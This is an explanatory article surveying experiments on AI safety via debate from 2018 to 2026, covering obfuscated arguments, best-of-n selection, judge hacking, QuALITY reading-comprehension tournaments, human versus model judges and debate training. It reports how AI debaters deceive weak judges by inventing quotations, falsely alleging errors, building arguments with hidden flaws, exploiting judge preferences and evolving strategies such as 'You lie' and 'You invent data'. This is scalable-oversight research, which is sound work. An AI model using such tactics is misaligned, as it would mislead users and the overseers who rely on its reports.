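# What language models learn when they are trained to win debates: the experiments of 2023–2026

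## Debate as a training game, and how to tell what it teaches

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than they do, and the one that convinces the judge earns a reward. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks beyond the supervisor's ability. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models could not yet hold a usable argument. Since 2023, several research groups have tried all or part of the method with language models as debaters.

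In debate training, a model is rewarded for persuading the judge. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, this should teach the model to give true answers. But if a model can learn to defend false answers successfully, the same training will make it a better liar. The outcome depends on the judge, the rules and the kind of question, and only experiments can determine it.

### The game of 2018

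Both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weak point in what the other has just said, so the judge has to follow only one line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible ones.

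The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains by playing against itself, can come close to such an equilibrium, as it did for Go and chess.

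An analogy from complexity theory gives some reason for the hope. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which outputs 1 when Alice wins. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can win if there is a statement x for which H outputs 1 whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another quantifier. A judge who only checks a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP. Watching perfect players debate over many turns extends this to PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed by most theorists to be much larger.

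Suppose, for example, that Alice gives a false count of the primes up to 2^20, or about a million. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After twenty halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle the debate with some subtraction and one primality check.

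Bob has the harder job, because at every step he has to know which half contains the error. The theorem allows for this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identifies this as a limit of the original framework, since the honest side may need an exponential number of steps. It gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number. Much of the later trouble with debate arises because real models have limited computing power.

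The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the players revealed in turn. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel games. In its post on the paper, OpenAI gives the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

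This may not carry over to language, because the players could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching against a fixed judge, without any training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) argues that whether debate favors the truth depends on the type of question. For a system of equations or a game of Go, anyone can see who won, and the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but for a choice between two immigration policies, a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

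### Why the claim concerns training

During training, the debate produces a reward. Afterwards, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, and what matters is the habits that the reward has left in the model.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could look for a model that writes software. One debater, the author, submits a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A human judge can check the version quickly, without reading the whole change. The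 verdict determines both debaters' rewards. Over many such debates, the author should learn to write code that survives review.

Unlike models trained to debate, two ordinary chat models in a one-off debate have not practised against the judge. If the judge does well, truth may have an advantage, or the model with the false answer may still be bad at defending it. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep making the debaters better at winning and measure whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls.

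### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a problem in *Debate update* that they had found while testing debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a minimal example in which a claim breaks down into sub-claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which.

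Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography in which two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. Anyone who could answer that for every X could narrow the range until they found a factor. The dishonest debater can therefore quickly make an argument that the honest debater can't refute without factoring the number.

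Barnes and Christiano do not expect this case to defeat debate, since the honest side might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find the bad step proves little. They worry more about their physics examples. They believed they could construct a hard-to-distinguish obfuscated argument for every physics question under study. To build one, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is false, the debater soon accumulates false but plausible premises to build on. It doesn't need to know which premises are false, so the strategy takes no more skill than honest play.

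The judge then sees a complicated argument that one debater considers sound, while the other suspects an error somewhere in it. Checking steps at random hardly helps, because if one step out of a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten has a one in a hundred chance of finding it. An honest argument can also be long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can claim just as vaguely that it contains a mistake. Penalizing long arguments or accepting every vague objection would therefore hurt honest debaters too.

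Barnes and Christiano found remedies for other dishonest tactics that appeared in the same experiments. For instance, if a debater shifts the meaning of an ambiguous statement, the opponent can question a copy of that debater saved earlier in the debate, without access to the later arguments. They had no remedy for obfuscation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues later tried to reduce with their prover–estimator protocol.

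### A test for transcripts

An argument in a trained debater's transcript counts as obfuscated if its conclusion is false, no single step is visibly wrong, and an equally skilled honest opponent fails to find the flaw within its budget.

The experimenter needs a reference answer to check an argument's conclusion, which is why so much of this research uses mathematics, code and reading comprehension. A checker can examine each step of the argument separately for errors, without considering the conclusion.

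An "equally skilled" opponent should be the same model as the debater, or one of the same strength, with as much room to think. The opponent in the transcript is often a poor guide to whether the flaw could be found, because it may have had only fifty words or may have learned that loud objections win more often than accurate ones. A fairer test gives the argument to a fresh copy of the model, tells it truthfully that the conclusion is false, and lets it try several times to name the bad step. One confirmed success is enough to show that the argument was not obfuscated. Repeated failure is what the definition predicts for an obfuscated argument, but it is weaker evidence because the opponent may just be clumsy. The test must limit the opponent's budget, since an opponent with unlimited time could find any flaw. If the opponent points out the error and the judge still sides with the dishonest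 debater, the fault lies with the judge.

Much successful deception is cruder than an obfuscated argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe critics trying to persuade a deliberately weakened judge. The critics invented quotations from the other side, falsely claimed that it had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters. In early trials without a word limit, the critic also wrote at increasing length and won almost every time. These tactics can fool a weak judge, but they are easy to expose or prevent. A text search can show that a quotation is invented, and redoing a line of arithmetic can show that an alleged error isn't there. An experimenter can also strip out the emphasis or hold both sides to the same length. A judge that can run such checks, or an opponent that can run them publicly, can counter these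 tactics. The same checks don't work against a truly obfuscated argument, so a false claim that wins by bluffing is much weaker evidence against debate than one that wins by obfuscation.

### Two ways to optimize for winning

The cheaper way to make a debater more persuasive leaves the model as it is. In best-of-n selection, the experimenter draws n arguments or answers from the model and keeps the one that the judge, or a separate rating model, scores highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, set out the arithmetic in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), where it used the method as a stand-in for training. Take a pool of N samples and rank them by score, with rank N the best. Draw n times with replacement and keep the highest. The sample of rank r wins if all n draws fall at rank r or lower, except where all of them fall strictly below it. Its chance of selection is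 therefore

(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n.

If we draw n = 10 samples with replacement from a pool of 50 and keep the one the judge scores highest, we keep the pool's top sample 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. We keep one of the top five 65% of the time, compared with 10%. As n grows, we almost always keep the top sample. Whatever the judge rewards, whether correctness or a confident tone, therefore becomes more common in the output.

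Training a model to debate changes its weights. In preference training, the experimenter collects pairs of arguments, marks the one in each pair that the judge found more convincing, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser. In reinforcement learning, the model holds new debates, the judge scores the results, and an update makes the higher-scoring statements more likely before the next round. In self-play, the same model usually takes both sides under different instructions, and each side meets a stronger opponent as training proceeds. The judge normally stays fixed, so that any change in its accuracy comes from changes in what the debaters write.

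Best-of-n can only pick from what the model already produces, and it selects separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common and spread a trick that works on one question to all the others. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limit of its own method, since longer training might select for a habit that fools the judge everywhere. A good result under best-of-n is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't replace testing what the model learns in training.

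### Who chooses the answer

Experiments also differ in whether a debater may pick its own side. In an assigned-side debate, each debater is told which of two answers to defend, and one of them must defend a false one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes debate this way, with two copies of a model defending alternative responses. Under the instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater is assigned one of two opposing statements, argues for it over three rounds, and may not concede or abandon it.

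Assigning the sides makes it easy to test the judge, because every debate has a right and a wrong side. Irving and colleagues fixed the sides in their digit experiment for a similar reason, because if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. For training, however, they wanted debaters to choose what to argue for, so that no debater would be rewarded for defending a falsehood on instruction. When sides are assigned, a model may spend half its practice learning to make false answers sound true.

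In the other main design, a proposer gives its own answer and a critic attacks it. The proposer can choose the correct answer, but the critic often isn't allowed to agree with it. Arcadia Alignment's prompts require the critic to argue that the answer is wrong and never concede, even when the answer is correct. Part of the pressure to mislead has therefore moved from one debater to the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?* avoids this by letting the critic decide whether it agrees. But changing the instructions may not be enough if the critic is still rewarded only when the proposer loses.

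### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. When the experimenter assigns the answers to be defended, only judge accuracy is informative. When the proposer chooses its answer, proposer accuracy is closer to the purpose of training, because the answer is what a user will eventually see.

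A proposer can improve even when the judge is often wrong because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge only has to be informative on average. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, this judge is right 48% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. But a correct answer still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training will push the proposer towards correct answers. Conversely, a judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate whenever the proposer improves, even though it does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

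For this reason Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts separate correct answers from wrong ones. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts and a false positive (FP) a wrong answer that it accepts; a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that it rejects and a false negative (FN) a correct one that it rejects. Then

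MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The invented example below shows one judge at two points in training, each time with 100 answers, of which 70 are correct.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 60 | 68 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 |
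| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 10 | 25 |
| All answers accepted | 70 | 93 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The proposer's reward has risen by a third, from 70 acceptances to 93, but its answers are no better than before. Judge accuracy has fallen by only seven points, because most answers were correct and a judge that accepts them all is usually right. The MCC has fallen by half, and the judge now accepts five in six wrong answers, up from one in three early on.

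This pattern is judge hacking, in which a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It is the main danger for a judge-only baseline, where the model earns a reward for its answer with no opponent to object. Kenton and colleagues call it reward hacking and identify it by a fall in the judge's MCC during training. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, an error that can't be detected from the proposer's reward alone.

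## Selecting the most persuasive arguments in debates over a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied best-of-n selection to chat models and measured how it affected the judge's accuracy. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which is the main early evidence in favour of debate. But the result comes from a single kind of task, in which the judge cannot see the text being debated and depends on what the debaters quote from it.

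### Stories the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 5,000 words. They chose questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. For each question they kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had rated the most tempting, so that the debater assigned the wrong answer could make a plausible case for it.

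Both debaters read the story, and the experimenters assign one answer to each. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and the transcript. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and the experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time, with a limit of 150 words each. In the consultancy condition, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions. Consultants get 300 words per round, so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate.

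The main model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the strongest debater. The judge therefore reasoned as well as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. Khan and colleagues present this as a stand-in for a human supervising a more capable system, but acknowledge that future systems may also surpass their supervisors in reasoning or other skills.

### Picking arguments by how well they persuade

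In the best-of-n condition, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument in each round. The rating model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each version next to a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong"). Each version's score was the probability the model gave to the debater's answer, and the version with the highest score went into the debate. The rating model could not see the story or the correct answer, so the selection favoured arguments that would convince an uninformed reader.

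Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that had read the story wrote up to 16 comments on a draft, the rating model picked the most helpful comment, and the debater rewrote its argument in response. This method helped less than best-of-n. The researchers suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

By combining these methods with four chat models they obtained 20 debaters, which met in a tournament of 40 matches over 291 questions. In each match, both debaters argued both sides of every question. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

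1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

The ratings set Claude 2.1 without selection at zero. Averaged over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. By the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 should win 69% of debates against Claude 2.1 without selection and 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16.

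Selection helped the weakest model most. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its unselected version in 77% of debates. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 53% against its best-of-4 version, and 32 samples brought no further gain. The choice of model mattered more than the method of selection. This complicates the main result, because the trend across all 20 debaters mostly reflects differences between weak and strong models, and only partly the amount of selection.

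### What selection did for true and false answers

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending the true answer and for defending the false one. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the true answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose.

The effect on the judge was measured by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge's accuracy is the share of these debates that the true side won. Accuracy rose with the debater's rating whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three throughout, and reached 76% with the best debaters.

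| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not tested |

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as n grew, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones, because their training from human feedback favoured honesty. Selection would then have more room to improve arguments for incorrect answers, partly by finding deceptive arguments that the model seldom produces.

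The difference between consultancy and debate fits the original argument for debate. A consultant can quote the lines that support its answer and leave out the line that disproves it, and the judge, who has not read the story, cannot know what is missing. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing line.

However, consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, so a judge who believed all of them would be right half the time. GPT-4-Turbo was right 54% of the time, which means it sided with truthful consultants only eight percentage points more often than with untruthful ones. Much of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore reflect how readily this judge agreed with anyone who argued unopposed. Debate also did well against the more demanding baseline of a judge who sees only the question, although without the story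 that judge had almost no information.

### How much of the result depends on quotations

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system and debaters could only argue, accuracy fell, because the false side could invent its own version of the story. Accuracy was higher when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, so the arguments around the quotations helped the false side on balance.

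The stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations and made up fewer quotations. Persuasiveness in this task depends largely on finding real evidence, and most of these questions have more real evidence for the true answer. A judge that follows its instructions rewards such evidence. With an early version of the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, and it followed the instructions only after the prompt was revised.

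The models' reluctance to lie may also have contributed. Debaters assigned the false answer sometimes conceded, against their instructions, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompts to make concessions rarer, and they tuned the debaters for win rate instead of judge accuracy to avoid rewarding them. They still leave open whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

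Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts by their human judges, across debates and consultancies, which gives some evidence about whether the false side won with arguments that nobody could have refuted. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had made poor use of the evidence. Often it had failed to quote a line from the story that clearly proved its answer or disproved a claim by its opponent. In 26%, it had not responded properly to the other side. A better honest debater could have won these debates with the same story. The correct answer was hard to demonstrate through quotations at all in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, some of which also had other causes. Those cases are closer to an argument that an honest opponent can't answer, but the obstacle was the limit on what counts as evidence, not a hidden flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

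Judge hacking was possible because the rating model and the judge were normally the same model, so selection could have favored arguments that exploited that judge's particular weaknesses. When the experimenters selected arguments with a different model, GPT-4-Base, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill. One would expect accuracy to be higher with a different rating model if selection had mainly been finding arguments that fool the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The test covers at most 32 samples, so it would miss a trick too rare to appear among them.

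### The same idea on nine tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how far the result extends beyond QuALITY. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had a hidden text, as in QuALITY. Five, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, had none, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw and could differ from them only in ability. The ninth combined text with images.

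In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro with assigned sides. In each round a debater wrote four arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive by comparing them with one another. Khan and colleagues had used the judge's model for this step, but Kenton and colleagues used the debaters' model, which they expected to be the best available model for assessing persuasiveness. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

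Selecting from four candidates instead of using one made the debaters somewhat more persuasive, but judge accuracy barely changed, and the difference was not significant. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-n is meant to imitate training. But choosing among four applies only weak pressure. It can at most bring out arguments that the model produces about a quarter of the time, so the result is little evidence of whether stronger pressure would help or hurt accuracy.

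Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters to cover a wider range of skill: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without selection. These debates had only opening statements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer. On tasks with a hidden text, judge accuracy rose with debater skill, and the true side's advantage grew slightly. On tasks without one, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judge accuracy hardly varied with skill, and the true side's advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends less on what the debaters write when it can work on the question itself.

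The weak trend in debates without a hidden text is hard to interpret, because debaters cannot rebut each other in opening statements and the judge was as capable as the best debater. The results were broadly similar with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge. At most, these results show that the strong link in Khan and colleagues' data may not hold on a different task.

Debate's advantage over an unaided judge also depended on the hidden text. On tasks with a hidden text, all judges except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than with the question alone, but they did better still when they could read the text. On tasks without one, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debates, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate than when it answered by itself. Khan and colleagues had seen signs of this in side experiments with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, where debate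 beat the best simple prompting method on only one of ten benchmarks that had no hidden text.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to QuALITY as a test of debate. Judges did no better after several rounds than after the first, which suggests that pointing out flaws in the opponent's case, which debate is supposed to add, contributed little. Checking quotations also seems to have improved accuracy more than the arguments did, and a human supervising a very capable system may have no such tool. They also note that in Khan and colleagues' results, accuracy may rise less with debater skill among the strongest debaters. This matters because training would start from strong debaters and optimize them further. If the trend flattens there, it is unclear whether more optimization would help, do nothing or eventually do harm.

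### Why judges chose the wrong side

Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, gave the wrong verdict, all from tasks without a hidden text. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of simple statements. In eleven of these the judge made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the false argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

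The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the false answer found a reading that supported it. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In one, the judge made a logical error, and another could not be settled without outside information. In the last two, an inattentive judge let the dishonest debater focus it on only part of the question.

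The logic failures don't meet the test for obfuscated arguments, because an equally able opponent found the flaw and pointed it out, so the fault lay with the judge. Exploiting an ambiguous question is a more interesting tactic, because the false side can do it without saying anything untrue, but clearer questions would prevent it. The sample is small, and it shows where an ordinary model judge fails against debaters that haven't been trained to win.

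In the same study, Kenton and colleagues took a preliminary look at debaters who defend their own answers. From the existing debates, they selected the side that matched the answer the debater model gave when asked directly. Judges recognized wrong answers much more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but they also accepted correct answers slightly less often. A training signal from debate would therefore be less likely to reinforce the model's existing mistakes, though judges would also reject some correct answers.

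### Evolving strategies that include lying

Best-of-n selects arguments separately for each question. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) instead selected whole strategies, written as short instructions to the debater. A winning strategy survives and applies to every later question, as a habit would in a trained model, but the model's weights don't change.

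The researchers began with 35 instructions in seven families. The rationality family included "You use logical deduction to win debates". The deception family included "You lie", "You invent data" and an instruction to claim falsely that everyone supports something. Four other families relied on authority ("You're god"), flattery, popular opinion and emotion. The seventh contained deliberately bad strategies and served as a control.

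Debaters used the strategies to argue over QuALITY questions before a judge who could not read the story. After each generation, the worse half of the strategies in each family was dropped, except in the control family, where the better half was dropped. A language model then wrote new variants of the survivors. This continued for 20 generations with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

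The run that Reedi and colleagues describe in detail used the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions. Rationality led for most of the run, and its average rating had risen by 69%, to more than 750, by generation 16. Deception overtook it in the last two generations.

This late change of leader is the closest these experiments come to a warning about longer optimization. Early selection removes bad arguments, which helps honest and dishonest strategies alike. After that, further gains may have to come from the judge's errors. But the lead lasted only two generations of one run, too little to establish a pattern. Each strategy also argued both sides, so a deceptive strategy could win points by defending a true answer with invented support. A high rating for deception therefore shows that this judge rewarded it, but does not by itself show that false answers won more often.

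Strategies with higher ratings tended to produce more accurate verdicts. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.89. That figure includes all seven families, even the one selected to argue badly. Incoherent strategies both lose debates and confuse the judge, so including them probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among competent debaters.

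The study's main purpose was to compare selection for persuasion with selection for truth. In the truth condition, two strategies formed a team that scored when the judge picked the correct answer, so selection needed the answer key. The rest of the tournament was the same in both conditions. Reedi and colleagues then measured the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. A large gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a method picks up peculiarities of the questions used for selection.

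Persuasion gave the smaller gap in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions (83%). The largest difference was about 14 percentage points. Truth selection was often more accurate on the practice questions, but persuasion frequently matched or beat it on new questions.

These results support the claim that selecting for persuasion, which uses no answer key, can carry over to new questions as well as selecting with one. They do not show that persuasion makes models reason better in general. Some conditions used only three, five or ten questions, and with so few it is easy to find strategies that happen to fit the key. Persuasion's advantage was clearest with little data. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, truth selection had a slightly smaller gap. A small gap can also come from doing less well on the practice questions. Reedi and colleagues advise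 against optimizing for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

### People as judges

Models judged all of these tournaments. Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment with human judges, 21 of whom gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main phase. Like the model judge, people were most accurate with debates, less accurate with consultancies and least accurate with the question alone. They were more accurate than the models in all three conditions. With consultancies, they were right 78% of the time, which means they sided with truthful consultants 56 percentage points more often than with untruthful ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, the difference was eight points.

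People also had a better sense of when they were right than the model judge, which was overconfident. Their accuracy rises to 94% on the 65% of questions that they answered with at least 75% confidence.

There is less evidence for human judges than for model judges that accuracy rises as debaters become more skilled. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, which agrees with the trend for model judges. But the two produced almost the same accuracy even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and models evidently differ in what persuades them.

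Across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%, whether the arguments were unselected or chosen by best-of-16. Questions, prompts and model versions also changed between these experiments, so that range could hide a small effect of selection, though a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Human judges' accuracy differed visibly between debates with weaker and stronger models, but there is no clear sign that selection itself helped.

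The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* removed the hidden text and used more recent models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, without any selection or training for persuasiveness. The experimenters balanced the groups so that about half of the human judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The share of judges who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

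Model judges gave mixed results on the same claims. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a statistically significant change, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no significant change.

These figures exaggerate the contrast with people, because most of the models already knew the answers and had less to gain. Runs in which the experimenters used instructions to give the models true or false beliefs allow a closer comparison, since initial accuracy was then only about 50%. In these runs, reading the debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten percentage points and GPT-4o's by seven, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Among the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given a false belief, reading the debate lowered accuracy from 13% to 8%. However,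 a judge that follows its instructions may treat an implanted belief differently from the way a person treats a real one.

Results from model judges are thus an unreliable guide to how people judge, and in both studies they were more pessimistic than the results from people. This matters for training, which usually relies on a model as judge because it needs far more verdicts than people can supply. The results don't establish that human judges are safe from optimized debaters, because neither study presented people with arguments selected to persuade people. The 2026 debaters had not been optimized at all, and Khan and colleagues selected their arguments to convince GPT-4-Turbo.

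## Training debaters on reading comprehension with assigned sides

One group at Anthropic and another at New York University (NYU) went beyond selection and trained models to win debates. Both used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read and assigned each debater a side. At Anthropic the debaters became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. At NYU the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, apparently because the debaters learned to present more evidence from the story. The debaters' replies to each other made little difference.

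### Training the debater and the judge together

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained both debaters and judges from Claude 2. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier work at Anthropic, models debating over several rounds had failed to engage with each other and had become incoherent. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

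The same model wrote the arguments for both answers. The judge then gave each answer a logit, the raw score from which a language model computes its probabilities. If ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits for answers A and B, the argument for A earned the reward

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B,

and the argument for B earned the same amount with the opposite sign. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge thought A nine times as likely as B, the argument for A earned ln 9, or about 2.2, and the argument for B lost as much.

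At first the judge stayed fixed, and the debater learned to exploit its preferences in style. When assigned the wrong answer, the debater would concede that the correct one looked right at first glance, then claim that a closer reading favoured its own. Radhakrishnan solved this by also training the judge during the same run, using the answer key, to predict the correct answer from a pair of arguments.

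Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning each made the debaters more persuasive, and selection still helped after reinforcement learning. The selection worked much as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, puts the debaters' overall gain at about 100 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a debater with a 100-point lead over its opponent should win 64% of their debates.

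Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others to test the judge. For comparison, he also trained a "blind" judge, which received only the question and the two answers.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure in the first column is an average over all the debaters, from the untrained to the most heavily optimized, so the rows differ only in how long the judge had trained. The rise of 4.6 points therefore comes from training the judge, not from training the debaters, and shows that a judge with an answer key can learn to read debates better. The blind judge did not improve, which suggests that the judge who read the debates was not simply learning which answers tend to be correct.

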